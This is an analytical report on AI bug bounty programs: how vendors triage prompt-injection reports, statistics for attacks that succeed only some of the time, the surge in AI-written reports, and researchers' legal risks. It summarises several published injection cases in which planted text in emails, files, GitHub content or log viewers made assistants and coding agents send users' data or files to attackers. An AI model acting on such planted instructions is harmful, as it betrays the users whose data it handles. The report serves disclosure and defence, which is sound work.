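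The timing of publication creates another bias. Aim Labs and Radware both waited until the vendor had fixed the flaw, and headlines such as The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* focus on the repair. Waiting protects users, but it also makes flaws that companies can fix more visible than those they can't, because a researcher who finds a weakness with no good remedy may have to stay silent for much longer.

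Searching only for CVE identifiers would produce yet another selection of vulnerabilities. EchoLeak has one, CVE-2025-32711, but Radware lists none for ShadowLeak, a very similar attack. OpenAI published its policy on assigning CVEs in November 2025, after it fixed ShadowLeak.

HackerOne sets a better example by disclosing flaws in its own platform. A GitHub list gives the titles of reports HackerOne has made public and what it paid for them, such as $10,000 for a way around its two-factor login requirement and nothing for some others. The list ranks reports by reader votes, so the most entertaining findings still get the most attention, but a similar list from an AI company would let outsiders see some of the dull findings that don't get blog posts.

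### Getting more out of the numbers

Selective publication matters less when the question is whether an attack is possible. Aim Labs and Radware each needed only one working demonstration to show that attackers could use planted text to steal data from a major company's assistant. Finding the same weakness at different companies also makes it unlikely that one engineer's mistake was the cause. But these were researchers' demonstrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often criminals steal data this way.

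The number of flaws found is a poor guide to a product's safety. Besides the quality of the software, the total can depend on how much the company pays, how many people are looking, and how much the program's scope covers. Totals can also include claims that are still being checked. Microsoft was still evaluating potential vulnerabilities when it announced the results of its 2025 contest.

Duplicate reports could be more informative. Suppose a company's staff know of 60 flaws, and outside researchers find 20, of which 15 are already on the staff's list. Since the staff knew about three quarters of the researchers' flaws, they may know about three quarters of all the flaws that such researchers could find. The estimated total is then:

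60 × 20 ÷ 15 = 80

The two groups have found 65 different flaws between them, so about 15 would remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. For software, the estimate will usually be too low because both groups find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones.

At the Pwn2Own contest of May 2026, all four successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude products used flaws that were already known, compared with one of the four successful attacks on OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic may have known about a larger share of the flaws in its coding agent, but the sample is very small. A company that knew about only half of its product's flaws would still get four known flaws out of four about 6% of the time, and more often if several contestants had found the same one.

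## How are findings judged when they occur only some of the time?

Bounty programs generally pay only for flaws that their staff can reproduce, but an attack on an AI product may work once and fail on the next try. OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks someone else's agent to work at least half the time. The other large companies ask for reproducible steps without setting a minimum success rate. Either approach can exclude an attack that usually fails but would still harm many people. Programs also reject findings for other reasons. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, a company accepted a finding that it or its bounty platform had first rejected, and only two of those rejections were about reproducing the flaw.

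### Why a second try can fail

Triage staff are used to flaws that repeat on demand. According to *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026), a practitioner's guide, they want a single command that returns the leaked secret every time. If the command fails, the report is probably wrong.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. NCC Group, a security consultancy, showed the effect with an injection that failed at first and then succeeded when the tester repeated the same input. Someone used to testing databases might have stopped after the first failure and concluded that the application was safe.

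The product may also change between the report and the test. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a problem that companies can't solve once and move on from. An attack that worked on Monday may fail on Thursday because Google added a filter in between, and the researcher may never learn why. HackerOne advises companies that change a safeguard during a program to post a notice with the time and version. tianpan.co recommends that they state in advance how long they will accept findings against an old version.

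Results may also differ between accounts, because the researcher's assistant may remember earlier conversations or have access to apps that the triager hasn't connected. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) dealt with part of this problem by requiring jailbreaks to work "from a clean chat". That suits a jailbreak, because the attacker controls the conversation, but in a third-party injection the conversation belongs to the victim and may already be long. An attack that always works in an empty test mailbox may work much less often in a full one. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes testing each attack on many conversation histories, since a real attacker wouldn't know which one to expect.

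### What the programs ask for

OpenAI's 50% rule, published on March 25, 2026, covers attacks in which planted text hijacks a victim's agent. OpenAI doesn't specify how many tries the researcher must make or what counts as one try. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes somewhat looser rules from the program's Bugcrowd page. Those rules require issues to be "consistently reproducible" but allow "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. A severe attack that works 30% of the time might qualify, though a researcher who read only the announcement wouldn't expect it to.

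Researchers also have to measure the rate on their own accounts. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that any account used as a victim must be a test account the researcher owns. This protects real people but makes it harder to learn how an attack performs in ordinary use.

Microsoft requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version of the product. This condition is clear for software on a customer's computer, but Microsoft can change a cloud assistant without the researcher noticing. Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID and an explanation of how the researcher expected the system to behave. The ID should help, since staff could use it to look up what happened instead of relying entirely on a new attempt.

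Anthropic won't pay for a report that isn't detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the issue. Google doesn't appear to publish a minimum success rate, although its 2023 criteria required some attacks to work reliably. Bugcrowd holds the human researcher responsible for a submission's accuracy and treats thin evidence as a warning sign. A researcher who saw a real flaw only once is at a disadvantage, because an honest report of a rare event can look much like one that nobody checked.

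### How many tries are enough?

Suppose an attack works exactly half the time, which just satisfies OpenAI's rule. A triager who tries it three times will see three failures 12.5% of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If an attack works half the time and a triager tries it three times, one accurate report in eight would look false because every try would fail. If the attack works 10% of the time, three tries will all fail 73% of the time. The triager would need 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

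Researchers can report how many tries succeeded, but a small count leaves a lot of uncertainty about the true rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range. If *p* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of tries, the 95% interval is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For eight successes in ten tries, *p* is 0.8 and *n* is 10, so the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. The table shows the intervals for several other counts.

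| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 12 of 50 | 24% | 14% to 37% |

Three successes in three tries are weaker evidence than fifteen in twenty, even though the observed rate is higher.

A triager who checks for five successes in ten tries will often get the wrong answer. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail the check 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time.

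Researchers can also mislead themselves by testing many versions of an attack and reporting the best result. If ten versions each have a true success rate of 40% and the researcher tries each one ten times, there is a 43% chance that at least one will succeed seven times or more. To avoid this, the researcher should choose one version and then count its successes in a new set of tries.

All these calculations treat the attempts as independent. Ten attempts in the same chat aren't independent, because the model's earlier answers affect its later ones.

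### Closed first, accepted later

In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes using ChatGPT for an ordinary purpose and receiving what looked like another person's medical information. The first report came back as "Not reproducible", and OpenAI's program marked a follow-up as a duplicate. After a further report, OpenAI reviewed the matter internally and found a technical flaw that occurred "only in narrow conditions". It reopened the case, rated it P1, the highest priority, and paid $2,000.

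OpenAI's account is more cautious than Uzonyi's. The company acknowledged that the output appeared to contain sensitive information unrelated to the conversation, but it didn't confirm that the information was authentic or belonged to another user, although Uzonyi's abstract says it did. The P1 rating is good evidence of a serious flaw, but it doesn't establish whether the output contained anyone's real data, or whose.

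Retrying the prompt was the wrong test in this case, because a privacy breach that happens once is still a breach. But a model can also invent a convincing medical record. Uzonyi recommends that someone with access to the company's internal logs check such reports before anyone closes them. This would take more time and require staff to look at private data, so it makes sense to reserve it for reports that contain specific personal details. Those details give the reviewer something to search for, though they don't prove that a leak is real.

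The second case had little to do with randomness. *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes an attack on apps built with OpenAI's models. Planted text made the model produce an image link with private data in its address. The app blocked the answer, but when a developer later opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image and sent the data to the attacker. PromptArmor reported this on November 17, 2025 and followed up four times. The report was closed on December 4 as not applicable.

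After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI reopened the report on January 22, 2026 and said it was working on a fix. It said it hadn't seen the original report because Bugcrowd had handled triage. PromptArmor concedes that prompt injections are hard to fit into existing categories, but the last step of the attack was an ordinary flaw in how a web page displayed text, and OpenAI's engineers recognized it once they saw it. Outside triage saves a company time but can keep a valid report from the people best able to judge it.

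*Claude Pirate*, a post on researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a way to make Claude send a user's files to an attacker. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that the attack could transfer up to 30 MB per file. Rehberger reported it to Anthropic on October 25, 2025, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the program's scope. Anthropic had already warned users about the general risk and advised them to watch what Claude was doing. It later told Rehberger that such flaws were in scope and blamed the closure on a "process hiccup".

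In the fourth case, Aonan Guan hijacked coding agents from three companies by planting text on GitHub. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, GitHub first called the finding a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 in March 2026. Both descriptions could be true if GitHub knew about the general technique but couldn't make this example work. GitHub now pays for such injections only if they have a concrete security impact.

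Guan's experience with Anthropic was different. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub credentials, confirmed that it could, and raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It then paid $100 and updated its documentation. Anthropic's May 2026 rules set that amount for reports that lead to a documentation change. This may explain the payment if the same rule applied in November 2025, but $100 is still a strange amount for a finding that Anthropic itself rated as critical.

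Other reports lead to fixes without a dispute. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft patched RoguePilot, a flaw that let hidden instructions take over Copilot in GitHub's online coding environment, after Orca Security disclosed it. OODA Loop's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes another attack, which could steal passwords and other secrets from private code. GitHub fixed it in August 2025 by blocking the route the data took. Such cases are less interesting to write about, so the published complaints probably make triage look worse than it is.

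### Rejections that stood

In July 2025, the security company Tenable tried to report that file names could carry instructions to Copilot's chat assistant. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records two requests for contact before GitHub told the company to use HackerOne, which Tenable said it couldn't do. The vendor decided not to release a fix because it expected Workspace Trust, a feature that lets users mark a project as untrusted, to prevent the attack. Tenable acknowledges that an attacker would have to either add many files or rely on the victim to approve more actions. The vendor's position is defensible if users can recognize a dangerous project, but people often open unfamiliar code because they want an assistant to explain it.

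*Training Data Vomit* (2026), a pseudonymous post, makes a more serious accusation, that Google closed more than ten reports of leaked training data as "Intended Behavior" and then silently fixed the problem. Google's stated reason for closing them was that the report didn't present a clear attack scenario. The evidence for a secret fix is weak. The post describes the change as both an immediate patch and a gradual improvement, and the latter could easily come from routine updates. It also includes a timeline that the author labels as satire.

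Long silences are hard to assess from outside. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* describes 94 days without a response from Anthropic, but it also documents that both of the author's HackerOne reports were dismissed, so the author did get an answer through the official channel. The author reserves the technical evidence for Anthropic and regulators, so other readers cannot tell whether the dismissals were wrong. In the better-documented case of ShadowLeak, OpenAI fixed the flaw about a month before telling the researchers.

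Reports of flaws that can be reproduced on demand can also stall in triage. In early 2025, a commenter called bflesch complained that Bugcrowd's staff wouldn't run a single command to reproduce a ChatGPT problem or forward the report to OpenAI. This is only bflesch's account of what happened.

### When are two prompts the same flaw?

Anthropic's rule of one payment per underlying cause works well for conventional code. If one missing check exposes ten pages, an engineer can add the check and fix all ten.

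For prompt injection, the cause can be defined so broadly that nearly every report is a duplicate. The Next Web attributes Guan's attacks to language models' inability to reliably separate data from instructions. If that counts as the cause, a company would only have to pay for one injection, but if each wording counts separately, a researcher could change a few words and claim a second reward.

A practical test of whether two reports describe the same flaw would be to fix the first flaw and see whether the second attack still works. But a fix might cut the second attack's success rate from 60% to 20% without stopping it, and the published rules don't appear to cover whether the second researcher would then be paid. HackerOne's method of setting a fixed payment for each bad outcome makes the decision easier, but it gives researchers little reason to look for a new route to the same outcome.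 tianpan.co suggests paying five to ten times as much for a new class of attack as for a known one, while still paying something for rediscoveries.

Companies can also find a flaw before the researcher does. *Even Claude agrees*, a news article from May 2026, describes a report that Guan filed on April 3 about a hole in Claude Code's sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent runs commands. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding. A spokesperson said the fix had shipped on March 31 and that anyone could view the code change. Guan accepted the timeline but said it was "not the core issue". The public code change supports Anthropic's explanation, but researchers usually can't verify an internal finding that a company hasn't fixed yet.

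Because Anthropic rewards only reports it can reproduce, a researcher who submits a single screenshot to be first could lose the reward to someone who submits complete instructions a week later.

### What a strong report contains

tianpan.co asks for at least 20 tries, the success rate, the exact input, the model version and configuration, and a full log of at least one success. Its example is a report of 12 successes in 50. That would fail a 50% rule, but the triager could run another set of tries and see whether the result was similar.

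NHIMG, a group that publishes security guidance, also recommends including time stamps and the state of the account, which let the company check whether a report came before or after an update. Microsoft asks for the specific product version the researcher used. If the product doesn't display one, the date, time and conversation ID are the best substitutes.

In a strong report on the planted email, the researcher might state that they made 20 tries in one afternoon, each in a new chat on a test account with memory turned off, and that the agent forwarded the mail 15 times. The report would include logs of all 20 tries. A reader might learn from the five failures, for example, that the attack works only when the mailbox contains few other messages.

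Some public databases already record results this way. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry dated March 16, 2026 that names the Google model tested and the company hosting it, and reports that the model passed 20 of 256 prompt injection tests.

The researcher also needs to demonstrate harm. An agent that repeats an attacker's phrase has followed planted instructions, but a triager may reasonably ask what the victim lost. The researcher can show this without exposing anyone by getting the agent to send a made-up password from one test account to another.

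Better evidence can raise a bounty by thousands of dollars. In early 2026, Microsoft's bounty program for its workplace assistant paid $8,000 for a high-quality report of a critical flaw that manipulated the model's responses, and $2,000 for a low-quality one. Severity mattered even more, since a flaw of the same kind rated important could earn up to $4,000, but nothing if Microsoft downgraded it to moderate.

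### Should the number of possible victims count?

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how many people an attacker can reach. An attack that works 10% of the time fails OpenAI's 50% rule, yet an attacker who sends it to 1,000 people should expect about 100 successes. The expected number of successes is the success rate multiplied by the exposure, which is the number of times the attack reaches a potential victim. The table compares three invented flaws.

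| Flaw | Success rate | Exposure | Expected successes | Works at least 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email that anyone can send | 10% | 1,000 people | 100 | No |
| Document shared within one team | 80% | 20 people | 16 | Yes |
| Accidental leak between customers | 1 in 100,000 | 50 million chats | 500 | No |

The attacker can also try again. If each email has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say whether a researcher may count all ten emails as one attack. If so, many weak attacks would meet the threshold. If not, the rule would exclude attacks that are likely to succeed when repeated.

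*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that a 50% threshold is far too high, and that even one success may be enough. Its main example is a terrorist group that needs only one jailbreak to get help with a weapon. That is a good argument about jailbreaks, but OpenAI's rule applies to hijacked agents. The post also notes that the program had rewarded only six reports, with a recent average payout of $250. Its author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold was also a major reason without knowing how many reports failed to meet it.

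Companies have good reasons to prefer a high threshold. If an attack works 1% of the time, a triager would need 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If each run of a slow research agent takes half an hour, that is about 150 hours of computer time. Fixes are also harder to check when an attack rarely works. Five failures in a row would be fairly good evidence that a company had fixed an attack that worked half the time, but it would take 29 for an attack that worked 10% of the time. Automation can reduce the work. Elastic, a software company, has built an AI agent that reproduces some bounty reports, but running the product hundreds of times still costs money.

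Exposure is also easy to exaggerate. According to tianpan.co, an 8% success rate means 80,000 unauthorized transfers a day if an agent makes a million tool calls a day. This assumes that every call contains an attack. If only one call in 10,000 does, there would be eight transfers a day. The company knows how many people use a feature, but the researcher usually doesn't, so the researcher should report the success rate and the company should estimate the exposure.

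In early 2025, when Google's abuse program still covered AI findings, Google similarly set rewards from $100 to $13,337 according to the probability and impact of an attack. Under its AI price list of October 2025, Google instead bases rewards mainly on the effect on the victim.

Multiplying success rate by exposure would work better for setting rewards than for deciding which reports to read. OpenAI could keep a 50% success rate as the standard for quick decisions and accept lower rates when the harm is severe and the researcher reports enough tries. Its Bugcrowd rules already allow for this. If OpenAI published a minimum number of tries for attacks below 50%, researchers would know how to use the exception.

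## How have AI-generated reports changed the programs?

Language models let people write convincing vulnerability reports with almost no effort, and several well-known programs cut or stopped payments in 2026 as a result. Most early AI-generated reports were wrong, but by spring many were correct, which gave the people who fix the software even more work. Vendors also now use their own models to find more flaws, so outside researchers increasingly compete with the companies that pay them.

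### Cheap to write, slow to check

Bounty programs pay for correct reports and don't charge for wrong ones. If a report has a 2% chance of earning $500, it is worth $10 on average to the sender. That is enough to justify a minute with a chatbot, but not a day of writing. The program has to check about 50 such reports to find one real flaw.

Skilled people still have to spend time checking reports. Google's Chrome security team said that triaging one report used to take between 5 and "30 or more minutes", according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). The table uses assumed times of 30 minutes to check each report and eight hours to fix each real flaw. The report counts are invented, but the changes in the number of reports and the share that are valid roughly match those at curl, a free tool for transferring data, between 2024 and 2026.

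| | Reports | Valid share | Real flaws | Hours of checking | Checking per real flaw | Hours of fixing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 100 | 15% | 15 | 50 | 3.3 hours | 120 | 170 |
| Many false AI reports | 200 | 5% | 10 | 100 | 10 hours | 80 | 180 |
| Many good AI reports | 400 | 15% | 60 | 200 | 3.3 hours | 480 | 680 |

False reports triple the work needed to find each real flaw. When the share of valid reports recovers, the work per flaw returns to normal, but the total work is four times what it was at the start. Better reports help users, but they lengthen the repair queue unless someone pays for more people to fix the flaws.

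### How the programs responded

curl isn't machine learning software, but its founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually detailed figures. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, from January 2026, Stenberg wrote that the program had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 since April 2019. More than 15% of reports had been valid in earlier years, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. curl stopped paying on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive to send made-up reports.

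Stenberg acknowledged that curl had a worse problem than most. HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful increase in reports over the previous year at similar paid programs, such as those for Ruby, Node and Rails. Nobody seems to know why curl attracted so much more junk.

Google tightened its open-source program in March. Some AI-generated reports had invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, while others described real coding mistakes that had little effect on security. *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) explains that Google began requiring researchers who reported memory corruption in its two highest tiers of projects to reproduce the bug through OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or point to a patch that the project's maintainers had already accepted. In April, Google stopped paying for product flaws in the two lower tiers.

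CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions. In the sentence it quotes, Google asks only for "higher-quality proof", so a researcher could apparently still use AI to find and prove a bug.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused submissions that spring. HackerOne runs the program with money from software companies. It had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% for finding flaws and 20% for repairs, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). The program rewarded researchers only after maintainers had fixed and disclosed the flaw, so false reports earned nothing, though they still took up maintainers' time. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*, the program said the balance between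 findings and "remediation capacity" had shifted, meaning it was short of repairs more than honest reporters.

GitHub kept its program open but changed who earns the most. In May, it began requiring a working proof of concept that demonstrates actual harm, and replaced cash with branded merchandise for reports that lead to a fix but show no significant security impact. It said researchers were welcome to use AI as long as they checked the results. In July, a few weeks after Huntr closed its open-source program, GitHub (2026) announced separate reward rates for the public and for an invitation-only group, starting with reports submitted on July 27.

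| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public bug bounty program used to pay $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Established researchers can still earn those amounts, but everyone else now gets half or less.

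On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source program. Markovic reported that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google calls the halt temporary and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, but it hasn't promised to resume accepting the reports then.

### Which machine learning projects does Google's halt affect?

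Before the halt, Google's rules covered all public repositories in the GitHub organizations it owns, plus selected repositories elsewhere. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / google issue stats* lists several machine learning projects under Google's main organization, including JAX, a library for training models; MediaPipe, which runs models on phones and other devices; and adk-python, a kit for building agents. TensorFlow has a separate GitHub organization and its own security policy, which covers everything in that organization. The halt very likely applies to TensorFlow too, because Google develops it, but the announcement doesn't name it.

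The halt covers the kinds of flaws that researchers often find in this software. Under Google's rules, product vulnerabilities include path traversal (the most common flaw in Huntr's AI reports) and memory errors in the code that reads files.

Some of these projects may have lost their rewards before October. In April, Google stopped paying for product flaws in its lower tiers, and even before that it paid nothing for code that accompanied research projects. The October halt removed rewards only from the two higher tiers. Even for flagship projects, the older rules offered at most $7,500 for a product flaw.

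Google still pays between $500 and $31,337 for supply chain flaws, which affect how software is built and distributed, so someone who finds a leaked password for publishing JAX releases could still earn a reward. Google also directs reports of flaws closely linked to its cloud or AI products to the programs for those products, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). A bug in the agent kit might qualify if it affects one of Google's own AI services, but would probably earn nothing if it affects only other companies' agents.

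### Many of the reports are now real

Before curl ended its bounty, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The number of reports dropped substantially after the rewards ended, Stenberg wrote on February 25 in *curl security moves again* (2026). curl had moved its reporting to GitHub when it stopped paying, and it returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. By April 22, however, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

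The new reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, although almost all reports showed signs of AI use. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day. *The pressure* describes twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project, with about half of the release cycle left. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on security reports and worried that colleagues would burn out.

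Better AI tools are a more likely cause of the improvement than the end of curl's bounty. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, and Firefox still pays for flaws. The replies came from an informal poll on social media, so they show that the trend extended well beyond curl but not how many projects did not see it.

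Google's complaint in October that most automated reports were invalid is more compatible with curl's experience than it sounds, because even at curl about 85% of reports don't identify a vulnerability. More of those reports now describe ordinary bugs worth fixing, which a maintainer may appreciate but a bounty program has no reason to reward. Google's program may also still attract more junk because it offered money.

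The increase in valid reports doesn't necessarily mean an increase in serious ones. The curl project last published a high-severity vulnerability in October 2023, and those found since have all been low or medium severity. But curl has had decades of careful review, and the same tools could find worse flaws in a young machine learning library that has had less.

### Competing with the vendor's own AI

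OpenAI uses its own models to hunt for bugs in-house, an effort it calls the Defense Factory, according to Pogorelec. It doesn't appear to have published how many flaws the effort has found.

Google's AI tools are finding flaws that outsiders can then no longer report for a bounty. Its PageBreak agent found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in Google's own web apps, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* reports that Chrome's AI tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, including a critical one, from reaching users in May 2026.

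Chrome had received more outside reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025, and Google changed its rewards to favor findings that its internal AI tools would miss. Researchers told SecurityWeek that some Chrome rewards were now a tenth of what they had been, though a complete attack on the browser could still earn up to $250,000. OpenAI raised its rewards later that year, but both companies may have wanted to pay mainly for flaws their own models can't find.

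The competition also makes outside research riskier. If a flaw carries a $5,000 bounty but there is a 60% chance that the vendor already knows about it, the researcher earns $2,000 on average for reporting it, and less if another outsider may have reported it first.

Outsiders still find vulnerabilities that a strong model misses. Anthropic's Mythos found one low-severity problem in its first scan of curl, while outside reports produced most or all of the twelve vulnerabilities awaiting publication that May. Many people with different tools and ideas probably search more widely than one scan. This is one comparison on one project, and a company that scans its own code daily may leave much less for others to find.

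Finding flaws internally doesn't solve the shortage of people to fix them. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, said that Google was "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI models had found inside and outside the company, and that this was affecting how Google handled Android security fixes. GrapheneOS is outside Google, but its account is consistent with the reason the Internet Bug Bounty gave for its pause.

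### What the remedies cost newcomers

Programs have tried or considered six main ways to reduce the burden, and all of them make it harder to start.

| Remedy | Who has used or considered it | Main cost to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Required working proof | Google, GitHub | More unpaid work before the first report |
| Reputation limits | GitHub | Few chances to make mistakes |
| Entry fees | curl considered them and declined | Money up front, and a way to pay across borders |
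| Invitation-only access | GitHub | Much lower pay until they qualify |
| Automated triage | Google's Chrome team, HackerOne | A machine may reject an unusual report |
| Payment for patches | Google | They must know the code well enough to repair it |

Requiring proof is probably the fairest of these because it tests the report rather than the sender. It also shifts some of the work of checking back to the sender. But it can exclude real flaws. Google's condition for memory corruption depends on an existing OSS-Fuzz test, so a researcher who finds a bug in code that no test reaches must first get the maintainers to accept a patch. Proof is also less decisive for a prompt injection, which may fail when the triager tries it. Google halted the program about six months after introducing its condition, but the condition applied only to some reports, so the halt doesn't prove that demanding evidence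 fails.

GitHub's reputation limit allows newcomers up to four initial submissions on HackerOne while they establish a record. If each report has an independent 15% chance of being valid, there is a 52% chance that all four will be invalid. For a careful newcomer with a 60% chance per report, the figure is under 3%. The limit should therefore rarely block people who check their work, although someone learning a difficult field such as agent security may need more than four tries. It also does little to stop a spammer who can keep opening new accounts.

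If a program charged a $20 entry fee and refunded it for valid reports, the sender in the earlier example would lose about $10 per report on average instead of gaining $10. A researcher with a 60% chance of earning $500 would still make $292 on average. Stenberg rejected fees for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because some people with real findings wouldn't pay. The second objection is especially strong for a project that offers no reward, since it would be charging volunteers to help.

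GitHub's invitation-only program costs newcomers the most money. A researcher can qualify with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Two high-severity flaws earn $10,000 in the public program, but would earn an invited researcher $40,000. A newcomer who qualifies this way therefore earns $30,000 less, while one who qualifies with seven low-severity findings earns $5,250 less. This rewards people who stay with GitHub, but gives a specialist who finds one serious flaw a year less reason to start.

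Automated triage could help newcomers by answering them faster. Google's Chrome team is shifting to a mix of fixed rules and AI, and HackerOne's system can already close some reports before a person reads them. The risk of wrongly closing a report is greatest for those that don't resemble earlier ones, which may include the most original. For AI products, a report about prompt injection may also contain text designed to take control of any model that reads it. A program needs to isolate its AI reviewer from such text and let researchers reach a person if the reviewer makes a mistake.

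Paying for patches addresses the shortage of repairs most directly. Google's Patch Rewards Program remains open and pays $100 to $15,000 for a patch, but only after it has stayed in the project for a month. The program covers projects that use OSS-Fuzz, according to Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules*. A newcomer who can find a flaw may not know how to repair it without breaking something else, and maintainers still have to review every proposed change. Google now also attaches AI-written patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports, and its own engineers check each one before a maintainer sees it.

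## What legal protection do researchers have, and what may they publish?

Researchers who follow a bounty program's rules can usually rely on the company's promise not to sue them. But many of these promises cover only ordinary security flaws, and companies rarely promise to leave a researcher's account open. Microsoft protects researchers more explicitly than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic do, and encourages people to try to bypass restrictions on its AI systems. All four companies limit what researchers may publish before a flaw is fixed, and OpenAI's private biology program requires participants to keep everything they find secret.

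### The legal risks of testing a model

The two US laws that matter most are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under the CFAA, a company can sue someone who gets into a computer without authorization or exceeds the access they have. Under section 1201, it can sue someone who gets around a technical lock on a copyrighted work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn that AI developers could use either law against people who test their models, though they note that applying the CFAA to attacks on models is legally complicated. Some violations are also crimes. Section 1201's criminal provision covers willful violations for "private financial gain", which might include testing a model to earn a bounty.

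The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability". That definition clearly covers finding a missing ownership check in a chat service, but less clearly covers testing whether a chatbot gives men and women different career advice. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also doesn't stop a company from filing a civil suit.

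Terms of service create another risk. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests in their terms. A company can sue a researcher who violates its terms or, much more easily, close the researcher's account.

Some tests are illegal even if the company permits them. A researcher who checks whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material could commit a crime if it does. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few gave guidance on such cases, in which even possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal.

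### Bans without lawsuits

Account bans are easier to document than lawsuits. In the clearest case, the artist Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney banned him twice. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Longpre and colleagues write that such suspensions come without refunds and their cost quickly reaches hundreds of dollars. Southen is a co-author of their paper, so its account isn't independent.

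Midjourney's terms prohibited using the service to try to violate other people's intellectual property, and users who did so risked legal action or a permanent ban. An earlier passage in the terms warned users whose knowing infringement cost Midjourney money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen's tests may have broken the rule as written, but it would be hard to show that a system copies protected images without prompting it for some.

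Longpre and colleagues also know of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so nobody can check whether the companies had good reasons. In another case, academics testing jailbreaks left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of their main study, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions.

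There appears to be no public case in which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Microsoft sued someone over a good-faith bounty report, or refused to pay a bounty because the researcher published too early. The closest thing to a legal threat came when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The two were already opponents in court, so this is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a bounty report.

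Researchers may still avoid risky subjects out of fear. Longpre and colleagues describe people choosing to study milder attacks or sharing their results only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They note that it leaves out anyone too worried to start, so it could understate the problem.

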